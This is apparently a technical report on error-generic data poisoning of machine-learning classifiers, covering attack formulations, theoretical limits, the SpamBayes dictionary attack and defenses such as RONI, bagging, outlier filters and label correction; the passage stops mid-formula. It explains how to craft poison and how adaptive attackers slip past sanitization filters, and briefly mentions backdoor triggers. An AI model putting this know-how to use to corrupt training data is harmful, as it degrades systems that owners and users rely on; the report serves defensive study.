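# Defense against error-generic data poisoning in training pipelines

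## What error-generic poisoning is and how it differs from targeted poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. In error-generic poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give wrong outputs and does not care which ones. For example, an attacker might make a spam filter block ordinary mail and pass junk until its owner has little reason to keep using it. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants a specific error, such as a filter that always passes mail from one sender but otherwise works well. The two attacks leave different traces in the data and the model, so a defense that suits one can miss the other.

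Research on error-generic and targeted poisoning developed around classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) note in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, their survey of more than 100 papers, that most of the literature deals with image classifiers. The two terms fit classifiers best and apply less neatly to language models trained on web text.

### The training pipeline and where an outsider can reach it

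To train a model on outside data, its owner first collects examples, such as emails, program files or pictures from websites. Paid workers, users or automatic tools then label each example with the answer the model should give. Next, the owner filters the collection. Researchers call this step data sanitization when it is meant to remove suspicious examples before training, and they call the set of possible examples that a filter accepts its feasible set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the error on the remaining examples is small. The owner evaluates the model on examples held back from training, releases it, and in many systems later retrains it on newer data.

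Collection is the step most open to strangers. Anyone who can send an email or upload a file to a scanning service can insert an example, but they can't always choose its label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit program files to a shared platform but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. It calls an attack under this restriction clean-label poisoning. In the image version that Cinà and colleagues describe, the attacker alters each picture too slightly for a person to notice, and the label still looks right.

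An attacker can supply false labels wherever a system accepts labels from its users. PDFRate, an online tool that detects malware in PDF files, let users confirm or dispute its verdicts. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that a malicious user could submit false corrections and degrade the tool over time. An attack that changes only the labels, not the examples, is called a label-flip attack.

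Attackers can use all of these routes again when a model is retrained after release. Vassilev and colleagues mention detectors of attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who can corrupt a sensor while that data is being collected can therefore alter the training data.

The effect of poisoning on evaluation is easier to overlook. If the held-back examples come from the same source as the training examples, some of the poison can end up in the test set, and the score then partly measures agreement with the attacker's data. To avoid this, a defender needs a clean reference set, meaning data they have good reason to believe nobody tampered with. Many defenses assume that such a set exists, but getting one is often harder than it sounds.

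### Whose inputs, and which wrong answer

Early poisoning research attacked two-class models (spam or not, malware or not), which can misclassify a given input in only one way. With ten classes, a handwritten 8 can be misclassified in nine ways. When Muñoz-González and colleagues extended poisoning to such problems, they distinguished attacks by which inputs the attacker wants misclassified and, separately, by which wrong class the attacker wants. An attack is targeted if it aims at a specific set of inputs, such as those of one user or one protected service, and indiscriminate if any input will do. It is error-specific if it aims at one chosen wrong class, and error-generic if any wrong class will do.

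The questions are independent, which gives four combinations. On a classifier of handwritten digits they look like this:

| | Any wrong digit will do (error-generic) | One chosen wrong digit (error-specific) |
|---|---|---|
| Any input (indiscriminate) | Digits of every kind come out as assorted other digits | Every digit comes out as a 4 |
| Chosen inputs (targeted) | 8s come out as anything except 8 | 8s come out as 3s |

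Muñoz-González and colleagues tested two of the four attacks on MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale digit images. They attacked multiclass logistic regression, a simple model that computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and converts the sums into probabilities. In the indiscriminate, error-generic attack, they added up to 60 poisoned images to 1,000 clean training images. The error rate almost doubled, and errors rose across all ten digits, though some, such as 5, were easier to damage. Adding the same number of images with randomly flipped labels did far less harm.

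In the targeted, error-specific attack, the attacker tried to make the model label 8s as 3s by adding up to 40 poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones. The error rate on 8s rose from roughly 20% to 50%, mostly because the model labeled more 8s as 3s. The error rate on 3s also rose slightly, and the rates on other digits hardly changed.

Muñoz-González and colleagues state explicitly that an error-generic attack in this scheme can be targeted or indiscriminate. Cinà and colleagues sort around 45 attacks on image classifiers by the same two questions, but other later papers blur the two. *MetaPoison* (2020), a paper on clean-label attacks, equates "error-generic" with "fully indiscriminate" and uses "error-specific" for an attack on all images of one class, birds, which the 2017 scheme would treat as a choice of victim. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and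 Lao, 2020) comes close to swapping the terms. Its "class-oriented error-generic" attack pushes all inputs into one chosen class, such as the digit 4, and its "class-oriented error-specific" attack ruins recognition of one class, such as the 9s, while sparing the rest.

The confusion over terminology predates the poisoning of multiclass models. In a footnote, Muñoz-González and colleagues complain that a 2016 paper by Papernot and co-authors on test-time attacks had already used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for what Muñoz-González's group calls specific and generic errors. A reader comparing papers has to look at the objective each attack optimizes, because the name alone doesn't identify the kind of attack.

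Unless stated otherwise, error-generic poisoning below refers to the top left cell of the table, which covers poisoning that causes wrong outputs of any kind across ordinary inputs. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of attacks on machine learning, also describes it this way, as a denial of service in which the attacker causes as many misclassifications as possible, regardless of class. Many papers call the same thing indiscriminate poisoning or an availability attack.

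NIST's 2025 terminology is mostly the same, but its glossary has no entry for "error-generic". The nearest category is availability poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as indiscriminate degradation of the model on all samples. They contrast it with targeted poisoning, which changes the predictions on a small number of chosen samples. NIST's "availability" heading also covers attacks that increase a model's energy use or response time, not only those that cause wrong answers. Cinà and colleagues, for example, describe a "sponge" poisoning attack that slows a model's predictions. Such attacks are outside the scope of this report.

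### The attack as two nested optimizations

Most of the strong attacks, and much of the reasoning about defenses, are based on one formula in which two parties each optimize something. The learner picks the parameters that best fit the training data. The attacker cannot change the parameters directly, so it picks training data that makes the learner's best fit perform badly on clean examples.

Write $D_{tr}$ for clean training data, $D_{val}$ for separate clean validation data, $D_p$ for the poison, and $w$ for the model's parameters. The error-generic attack is

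$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; L(D_{val}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w).$$

The right-hand part is ordinary training, which chooses $\hat{w}$ to minimize the learner's objective $\mathcal{L}$ on clean data and poison together. In the left-hand part, the attacker chooses the poison to make the loss $L$, which grows as the model's predictions get worse, as large as possible on data that contain no poison. $\Phi$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as those that keep pixel values within the legal range. In this formulation, filtering the data only restricts the attacker further, to examples inside the filter's feasible set.

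The two levels make the problem expensive. To know how good a piece of poison is, the attacker has to train a model on it, and then has to work out in which direction to change the poison. For a model whose predictions depend on the training data only through $w$, the direction for a single poisoned example $x$ is

$$\nabla_{x} L = \left(\frac{\partial \hat{w}}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{w} L .$$

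The factor $\nabla_w L$, which describes how the validation loss changes with the parameters, is easy to compute. The other factor, which describes how the fully trained parameters change when one training example changes, is harder. If the learner's objective is convex (so any local minimum is also a global one), the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ is zero at the trained parameters. Requiring it to stay zero as $x$ changes gives a system of linear equations for the second factor. Solving this system directly takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters and memory that grows with the square. Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a small neural network with more than 450,000 parameters, for which the system's matrix would have about 200 billion entries.

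Back-gradient optimization cuts training short after a fixed number of steps, then traces those steps in reverse to compute the direction in which to adjust the poison, without storing every intermediate state. Sixty steps were enough for the digit attacks. The reduced computation also matters to defenders because it determines which models an attacker can feasibly attack with optimized poison instead of crude label flips.

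An error-specific attacker solves the same inner problem with another goal on the outside:

$$\min_{D_p \in \Phi} \; L(D'_{val}, \hat{w}),$$

where $D'_{val}$ holds the validation inputs with the labels the attacker would like the model to give. In the digit experiment it consisted of 8s labeled as 3s. An attacker who wants the other digits left intact adds them with their true labels. The error-generic objective only pushes predictions away from the truth and takes whatever mistakes come cheapest, while the error-specific objective pulls them toward a chosen answer. With two classes, moving away from the truth and moving toward the other answer amount to the same thing, which is why the distinction had to wait for multiclass problems.

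A certificate is a proven limit, under stated assumptions, on the harm that any attack within a stated budget can do. In the formula, it is an upper bound on the outer maximum over every permitted $D_p$, including poison that nobody has thought of yet. Testing a model against a known attack gives only a lower bound on that maximum, even if the attack does little harm, because a better attack may exist.

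### What the attacker knows and how much poison it takes

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the model and the learning algorithm. Few real attackers know this much, but the setting shows the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what any user of the system can observe. Gray-box attacks fall in between, and Muñoz-González and colleagues classify them by what the attacker lacks. An attacker without the training data collects substitute data from a similar source. An attacker without the learning algorithm optimizes the poison against a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the real one.

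Poison made for one model sometimes harms another. On a collection of spam and legitimate emails, Muñoz-González and colleagues found that poison made for one linear model harmed another linear model about equally. The same poison did less damage to a small neural network, though the effect was still noticeable. Poison made for the neural network did much less damage to the linear models. Keeping the model secret therefore gives a defender some protection, but how much depends on which model the attacker uses as a stand-in, which the defender has to guess.

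The attacker's knowledge of the defense is a separate factor. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defense is in use, and Vassilev and colleagues include such attacks in the white-box setting. A filter that stops poison from attackers who don't know about it may do nothing against poison designed to evade it.

Papers usually express the attacker's budget as a poisoning rate, defined here as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Some papers divide by the total instead. Adding 60 poisoned digits to 1,000 clean ones gives a rate of 6%, but the poisoned digits make up only 5.7% of the total, which is consistent with the "less than 6%" that Muñoz-González and colleagues report. The gap widens at higher rates, and equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples give 100% by the first measure and 50% by the second. In the same researchers' spam experiment,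 linear models reached error rates of up to 30% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, or about 18 poisoned emails for every 100 clean ones.

### What the difference means for a defender

The third kind of attack in most surveys is the backdoor, a behavior planted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) treats it as a variety of targeted attack and gives a bright sticker and a particular type of sunglasses as examples of triggers. As *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) points out, a backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and also to the input at the time of use, to add the trigger. An error-generic attacker needs access only to the training data, since the model fails on inputs that ordinary users supply.

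Error-generic poisoning can be easier to detect than a backdoor because it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, which standard tests measure. A backdoored model can still score well on inputs without the trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, monitoring standard performance measures usually detects availability poisoning. Error-generic poisoning therefore suits an attacker who supplies data better than one who supplies finished models, since a customer who pays an outside firm for training can test the model it returns. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) concludes that most indiscriminate attacks would fail that check.

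Targeted damage is harder to notice than error-generic damage, even without a trigger. In the digit experiment, a 30-point rise in the error on 8s lowers overall accuracy by only about three points, because 8s make up roughly a tenth of all digits. A defender who checks only overall accuracy might attribute the drop to chance, though the error rates for each class would reveal it immediately. If the attacker targeted a single image, neither measure would reveal the damage.

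However, the accuracy test works only with a clean reference set and some idea of what the score should have been. A team that trains a model for the first time on poisoned data has no earlier score to compare, and may conclude that the task is hard. Slow poisoning through user feedback spreads the drop in accuracy over many small updates, so each drop may be too small to notice. Even when the test works, the owner learns of the problem only after finishing and paying for the training run, and still doesn't know which examples to remove.

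General damage also tends to need more poison than targeted damage. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* contrasts an attacker who might need only 50 poisoned points to flip a single test prediction with one who must raise test error by 10% while controlling 1% of the data. *MetaPoison* compares the two goals more directly by using one method for both. Indiscriminate poisoning added only a few percentage points of error, while the more targeted versions could reach double-digit success rates. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because an objective covering a whole held-out set of images places many more constraints on the poison than one covering a few. The damage also varies by model. Muñoz-González and colleagues raised the error of logistic regression on three digit classes from 2% to 4.3% with ten poisoned images per 1,000, but the same proportion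 barely changed their neural network's error. They call the neural network experiment a proof of concept, and it is too small to show that neural networks are safe.

Despite these advantages, defenders have nothing definite to search for, because an error-generic attack has no trigger to reconstruct and no particular victim whose predictions might look odd. Cinà and colleagues sort defenses into six families. Four of them (inspecting the finished model, cleaning it, reconstructing the trigger, and screening inputs at the time of use) are mainly for finding or disabling backdoors and, in the case of cleaning, targeted poisoning. The NIST taxonomy lists only the other two for availability poisoning: sanitizing the training data, and changing the training algorithm so that a corrupted minority of examples has less influence.

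Error-generic poison can look like ordinary bad data, since large collections contain wrong labels anyway. Muñoz-González and colleagues mention that users often report labeling errors in VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware and that researchers use as a source of labels. A filter strict enough to remove every doubtful example would also remove unusual but legitimate ones, which a model may need. Human inspection helps only in some cases. The poisoned digits made to attack logistic regression were visibly altered, but those made to attack the neural network looked the same as the originals, apart from their wrong labels.

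Because error-generic poisoning resembles ordinary bad data, it is also hard to say how often it happens. Vassilev and colleagues list three real poisoning incidents, all against systems that kept learning after release: users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make offensive statements in less than a day; attackers flooded Google's Gmail spam filter with millions of emails so that later malicious mail would pass; and someone submitted variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal so that it would be misclassified. None fits the error-generic pattern well, since the attackers wanted a particular kind of failure in each case. Perhaps few attackers benefit from general damage. But an owner whose model got slightly worse after an update, for no visible reason, would probably blame the data and never report an attack.

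## 1985–2012: the theory of malicious noise and the first poisoned filters

Theorists began studying deliberately corrupted training data about twenty years before researchers poisoned working spam filters in experiments. The theory sets a limit on how much corruption any learner can withstand, and the experiments show that a filter in everyday use can fail at levels far below that limit.

### A limit that holds for every learner

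In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning from examples, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. An unknown rule sorts inputs into positive and negative. The learner receives random examples and must output a rule whose error is below a chosen level ε. It must succeed with high probability, whatever the true rule is and however the inputs are distributed.

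In 1985 Valiant added an adversary to his model of learning from examples. Each example the learner requests comes from the adversary with fixed probability β. The adversary can return any input with any label, knows the true rule and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner's error is measured only on genuine inputs, so this is error-generic poisoning in its most general form.

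Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε in this model unless

$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

For an error of 10%, the limit on β, the poisoned share of all examples, is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Expressed as a poisoning rate, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, the limit is exactly ε, which here means ten poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones.

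The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same training data but need different answers. Kearns and Li state it abstractly, but it is easier to follow with mail. Suppose a filter has to learn how to treat two newsletters, Red and Blue. In world A, Red is spam and Blue is legitimate. In world B, Blue is spam and Red is legitimate. In both worlds the unwanted newsletter makes up 10% of genuine spam, the wanted one makes up 10% of genuine legitimate mail, and all other messages are easy to classify. The attacker adds copies of the wanted newsletter to the messages labeled as spam:

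| Messages labeled as spam | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 900 genuine | 900 genuine |
| Red | 100 genuine | 100 from the attacker |
| Blue | 100 from the attacker | 100 genuine |

The attacker does the reverse to the messages labeled as legitimate. It supplies 100 of the 1,100 messages in each pile, or 9.1%. The learner receives the same counts in both worlds, so whatever it decides about Red is wrong in one of them, and it misclassifies either 10% of the genuine spam or 10% of the legitimate mail. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because the learner must succeed with high probability in both worlds. An attacker who controls more than 9.1% of the messages can produce the same counts by sending genuine messages part of the time.

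More data doesn't help either, because the counts in both worlds grow together. Below the limit, the amount of data needed grows rapidly as β approaches it. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives a minimum sample size on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$, where Δ is the distance between β and the limit and d measures how rich the set of possible rules is, so halving Δ quadruples the first term.

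Kearns and Li also proved that a learner can still succeed if β is below ε/4 and the set of possible rules is finite. With enough examples, it can search for a rule that disagrees with at most a share ε/2 of them. Take ε = 10% and β just under 2.5%. The true rule disagrees with at most about 2.5% of the sample, since only malicious examples can contradict it. A rule with 10% error disagrees with at least 9.75%, even if it agrees with all of the poison, so a cutoff of 5% separates the two. However, the search may take impossibly long.

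Random errors are much easier to handle than malicious ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that many efficient algorithms can be adapted to reach high accuracy when labels flip at random, as long as the flip rate is clearly below one half. They compare Valiant's adversary, who can corrupt only a random subset of the examples, with an attacker who sees the whole dataset and chooses which examples to corrupt. With unlimited computing time, a learner can keep its error within a constant multiple of the corrupted share against either attacker. With realistic computing time, the two are still essentially equivalent if the learner must handle every distribution. If it only has to handle one known distribution, Blanc and colleagues show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the corruption rates it can tolerate from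 the two attackers can differ by any factor.

The limit doesn't predict how much damage poison will do in a particular dataset. Its proof requires two plausible rules that disagree on a share of exactly ε of the genuine inputs. If nearly every input in a dataset is easy, there may be no such pair, and 9.1% poison might do little damage. Staying under the limit doesn't make a system safe either, because an ordinary learning algorithm can do far worse than the best possible one.

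### A dictionary in the spam folder

SpamBayes is an open-source spam filter that had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, considered an organization that regularly retrains the filter on everyone's incoming mail. Their attacker could write any message body but had little control over the headers. The victim always correctly labeled the attacker's messages as spam, so the attack needed no false labels.

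SpamBayes gives each word w a score that depends on how often it appears in each kind of mail:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w},$$

where $s_w$ is the share of spam messages containing the word and $h_w$ is the share of legitimate messages containing it. The filter pulls the scores of rare words toward a default value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default it treats messages up to 0.15 as legitimate, those above 0.9 as spam and the rest as unsure.

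The attacker sends emails that contain an entire dictionary. If a word appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages, its score is 0.09, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. After 101 dictionary emails are added to the spam messages, the word appears in 106 of 5,101 of them, and its score rises to about 0.68. The scores of most other words in ordinary mail rise at the same time.

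Nelson and colleagues tested this on mail from the TREC 2005 spam corpus, which is based on Enron emails. They added 101 attack messages to 10,000 ordinary ones, so the attacker controlled 1% of the training mail. When the attack messages contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet newsgroups, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. The attack caused errors on every kind of legitimate mail but hardly changed how the filter treated spam. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

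Kearns and Li's favorable result implies that an exhaustive search could keep the error to just over 4% with 1% malicious examples, if one of the available rules classifies all genuine mail correctly. Real mail may not meet that condition, but the gap between 4% and SpamBayes's 36% suggests that much of the weakness came from how SpamBayes learned.

The 1% figure also understates the attack's size. When the attacker supplied 2% of the messages, the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. A simple check on message length would have caught it. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that such checks were possible but thought attackers could adapt, and they didn't pursue the question.

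### Reject On Negative Impact

Their main defense, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), judges a message by what it does to the filter. To screen a candidate message, the owner takes these steps:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail that is presumed clean.
2. Train the filter on the 20 messages and count its mistakes on the 50.
3. Train it again on the 20 messages plus the candidate, and count again.
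4. Do this for five separate draws and average the change.
5. Reject the candidate if the filter gets clearly worse.

Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on 15 repetitions of each of seven dictionary attack variants. It caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of correctly recognized legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the test set. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a threshold between the two values separates the groups. The experiment was small, and the researchers called it preliminary.

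It is a little surprising that ordinary spam did so much harm, but with only 20 training messages, any single addition matters. The small training set also makes the test sensitive. One dictionary email among 10,000 messages would probably change the filter too little to measure.

RONI requires a lot of computation because the owner has to retrain for every candidate. Even if all candidates share the same five draws, screening 10,000 messages takes 50,000 extra training runs. That is feasible for SpamBayes, which learns by counting words in 21 short texts, but not for a model that takes hours to train.

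Testing messages one at a time can also miss an attack spread across many emails. An attacker could divide the dictionary among them so that each does no more harm than ordinary spam and passes the threshold, while together they cover the whole vocabulary. With a filter that ignores any word seen in fewer than five spam messages, a single poisoned message would have no effect, even if five together changed the filter a great deal. The owner could test messages in groups, but 10,000 messages form about 50 million pairs, and an attacker could spread the attack over more than two messages.

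RONI depends on clean mail as well. The experiment drew its mail from the filter's initial training pool, so the comparison is unreliable if an attacker has already poisoned that pool. The test mail must also resemble the mail that the attack harms. Nelson and colleagues built a targeted attack that blocks one expected email, such as a competitor's bid, by sending spam that contains its likely words. RONI couldn't distinguish those messages from ordinary spam because they harmed a future email that wasn't in the test set.

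Nelson and colleagues also tried keeping the poisoned messages in the training data and adjusting the filter's thresholds. The dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so it might leave their ranking unchanged. They trained on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds. SpamBayes then stopped labeling legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail.

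### Votes among models trained on parts of the data

Intrusion detectors had a similar problem, but no clean data to train on. An anomaly detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the recorded traffic it trains on contains an attack, the detector learns that the attack is normal and misses it later. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues wanted to clean such recordings automatically, since nobody can check hundreds of hours of traffic by hand.

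They cut about 500 hours of traffic into slices of three to five hours and trained a small model on each slice. Every model then labeled every packet as normal or abnormal. They removed a packet if the share of models that labeled it abnormal exceeded a threshold V, and trained the final detector on the remaining packets. In a variant, models trained on more packets got more weight.

The method relies on attacks being brief. Suppose there are 100 models and V is 70%. If an attack appears in 20 slices, those 20 models accept its packets and the other 80 should flag them, so the method removes the packets. If the attack appears in 40 slices, only 60 models flag its packets, and the method keeps them. To remove an attack, the share of poisoned models must be smaller than 1 − V. Lowering V removes more attacks but also more rare, legitimate traffic.

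Cretu and colleagues report a fivefold increase in the average detection rate, but they concede that the assumption fails for attacks that persist through most of the recording. An attacker who knows about the defense would therefore spread the poison thinly over the whole period. The group's answer was to have several sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, so that the attacker would have to fool all of them. The time-slice vote needs far fewer training runs than RONI and no clean reference set, and it can remove packets that do harm only as a group. Later researchers turned votes among separately trained models into defenses with proven guarantees.

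Kearns and Li had used a related idea in their theory to make an ordinary algorithm tolerate malicious examples. Their method runs the algorithm many times on small fresh samples, so that at least one run probably sees no poison. If 1% of examples are malicious, about 60% of 50-example samples contain none. The method then keeps the rule that disagrees least with a larger sample, which can itself contain a little poison.

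Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011), in *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, chose subsets of the training data at random instead of by time. They used bagging, which trains many models, each on examples drawn with replacement from the training set, and combines their outputs. They argued that poisoned examples are a kind of outlier, and earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the most unusual examples are less likely to be drawn. They tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detector, and called the results preliminary but very promising.

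Giving unusual examples a lower chance of being drawn probably matters a good deal. A sample as large as the original set leaves out any given example about 37% of the time, so a single poisoned example still reaches most of the models. If 100 of 10,000 messages are poisoned, each sample will contain 100 poisoned messages on average. Plain bagging therefore doesn't reduce the average share of poison in each model's training data, while weighted drawing does so only if the poison looks unusual.

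### One carefully placed point

The dictionary attack was crude because it used as many words as possible. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, asked how much harm an attacker could do with a single well-chosen training point. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on both sides. Only points at the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary affect where the boundary goes.

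They assume a white-box attacker, who copies a point from one class and gives the copy the other class's label. The attacker then applies the nested optimization described earlier to this one point, moving it in small steps in the direction that most increases the validation loss, until the loss stops growing. This works because small movements of the point shift the boundary smoothly, as long as the same points continue to determine the boundary.

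In a demonstration with two clouds of 25 training points each, the procedure reliably found harmful positions, and the researchers also reported significantly higher error on pairs of handwritten digits such as 7 and 1. The harm from poisoned examples depends heavily on where they lie, so their number is a poor measure of an attack. One point among 50 is still a poisoning rate of 2%, so the demonstration doesn't show that a single example could ruin a model trained on millions.

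The most harmful position also depended on the type of boundary. With a straight boundary, the loss kept growing as the point moved away from the real data, so Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had to confine it to a box, and it ended up in a corner. With a curved boundary based on the distance between points, a very distant point has almost no influence on the others, and the procedure settled on a position inside the search area. A defender who removes distant points would therefore remove the most harmful point for a straight boundary, but might miss the one for a curved boundary.

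## 2017–2018: outlier removal, a bound on the remaining damage, and attacks that pass the filters

Removing distant training points is an obvious defense against the one-point attack on a straight boundary, and it takes much less computation than RONI. In 2017 and 2018, researchers worked out how much protection such filters give. The filters made some datasets nearly immune but left others easy to poison, and an attacker who knew about the filters could get past all of those tested.

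### A one-dimensional example

Suppose two classes of 100 points each lie on a line. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, with means of −1 for the negative class and +1 for the positive class. A simple classifier puts its boundary at 0, midway between the two means. It misclassifies about 2.3% of the points, those that lie more than two standard deviations from their class mean toward the other class.

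An attacker adds three points at −50 and labels them positive. The mean of the positive class becomes

$$\frac{100 \times 1 + 3 \times (-50)}{103} \approx -0.49,$$

and the boundary moves to about −0.74. Some 30% of the negative class now lies on the wrong side, while almost no positive points do, so overall error rises to about 15%. The poisoning rate is only 1.5%, or three points for 200 clean ones.

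Now suppose the defender rejects any positive point more than 3 units from +1. The attacker's best option is to place all three points at −2. The positive mean drops only to 0.91, and the boundary moves to −0.04. Slightly more negative points and slightly fewer positive ones fall on the wrong side, so overall error stays near 2.3%. The filter accepts all three poisoned points but still prevents the damage, because it limits how far each point can pull the mean. It also removes almost no clean data, since a clean point practically never lies six standard deviations from its mean.

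Real data have many features, which makes a cap on distance much looser. Suppose each example has 10,000 features that vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, and only one of them differs between the classes. A typical clean point then lies about 0.5 × √10,000 = 50 units from the center of its class, so a filter based on distance has to accept points that far out or discard much of the clean data. The attacker can move a positive point the full 50 units along the one feature that differs, which puts it near −49, almost where it was without a filter.

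### Five filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that follow the same procedure. The defender computes a score for every training example, clean or poisoned, that measures how unusual it is. For each class $y$, the defender then picks a threshold $\tau_y$ and trains only on examples that score below it. The feasible set is

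$$F = \{(x, y) : s(x, y) < \tau_y\}.$$

In their experiments the thresholds removed the 5% of each class with the highest scores. The filters differ only in the score:

| Filter | Score $s(x,y)$ | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to class center | $\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2$ | Examples far from the average of their class |
| Slab | $\lvert (\mu_+ - \mu_-)^\top (x - \mu_y) \rvert$ | Examples far from that average along the line joining the two class averages |
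| Training loss | $\ell(\hat{w}; x, y)$ | Examples that a model trained on the unfiltered data fits badly |
| Singular-value residual | $\lVert (I - VV^\top)\,x \rVert_2$ | Examples that lie largely outside the main directions of the data |
| Nearest neighbors | Distance from $x$ to its fifth-nearest neighbor | Isolated examples |

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the means of the positive and negative examples, and $\mu_y$ is the mean for the example's label. The parameters $\hat{w}$ come from training on all the data, including the poison. The columns of $V$ are the main directions of the data, found by singular-value decomposition. The defender keeps just enough of them to leave 5% of the data's squared norm unexplained.

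The slab filter is meant for the problem with 10,000 features. It measures points only along the line between the class centers, so in that example it would use only the informative feature and reject a point at −49. The training-loss filter works similarly for a linear model, but it learns the relevant direction from the data.

The 5% quota was large enough for the filters to remove all of the poison, since the attacker's budget in these experiments was at most 3%. The Enron spam dataset has 4,137 training emails, so the attacker could add 124 and the filter removed about 213. Koh and colleagues tested several older attacks from the literature, and none got past the filters.

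*Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) gives the reason. The attacks of the time optimized only for damage, with no limit on how conspicuous the poison could be, so the poisoned points looked quite different from genuine ones. The detector in that paper resembles the nearest-neighbor filter, except that it measures distances only to examples the defender trusts. A group of poisoned points therefore can't make its own members look normal, but the defender must collect the trusted examples. Koh and colleagues considered it an open question whether a small trusted set could stop attackers without also rejecting unusual clean examples.

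### Correcting labels instead of removing examples

According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a label-flip attack produces no strange-looking examples that might alert the victim. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu wrote that outlier removal is of limited use against label flips and proposed correcting suspicious labels instead.

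Their method relies on the fact that harmful flips tend to be far from the boundary, where a flipped point sits among points with the opposite label. For each training point, the defender does the following:

1. Find the point's k nearest neighbors in the training set.
2. Work out what share of them has the most common label.
3. If that share is at least a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1, give the point that label. Otherwise, leave its label alone.

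The defender can repeat the procedure until no label changes.

To test it, Paudice and colleagues built a strong label-flip attack against a linear classifier. At each step, the attack tries flipping each remaining label, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that does the most damage on separate data. Choosing 20 flips among 100 training points takes 1,810 training runs, which may be why the experiments were small. They covered three two-class problems (breast-cancer diagnosis, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, and spam detection), with ten random splits per dataset and 100 training points in each split.

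Flipping 20 of the 100 labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on the cancer data, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. With label correction, the error stayed close to its clean level on the cancer and spam data and rose very slightly on the digits. Without an attack, correction increased the error a little, probably because it relabeled some genuine points where the classes overlap.

The main experiment used η = 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always has at least half of the neighbors, so this setting replaces every label with the majority label around it. In effect, the linear classifier is trained to imitate a nearest-neighbor classifier. Higher thresholds changed fewer labels and gave less protection. Larger neighborhoods helped under heavy poisoning but did slightly worse under light poisoning, so the choice of k matters. Paudice and colleagues chose it using a validation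 set that the attacker couldn't alter, which had 100 points, as many as the training set.

The vote picks the wrong label wherever flipped labels outnumber true ones. An attacker who flips a cluster of neighboring points could cause the method to flip the remaining true labels there too. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated attacks to future work and expected them to require more advanced techniques.

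### A bound on the damage that remains

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how to calculate an approximate certificate for a particular dataset and filter. In their setting, the defender removes every example outside a feasible set $F$ and trains a linear model on the rest. The white-box attacker can add examples but can't change existing ones.

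The model is a support vector machine, which gives each example a score $w^\top x$ and uses the hinge loss

$$\ell(w; x, y) = \max(0,\; 1 - y\, w^\top x),$$

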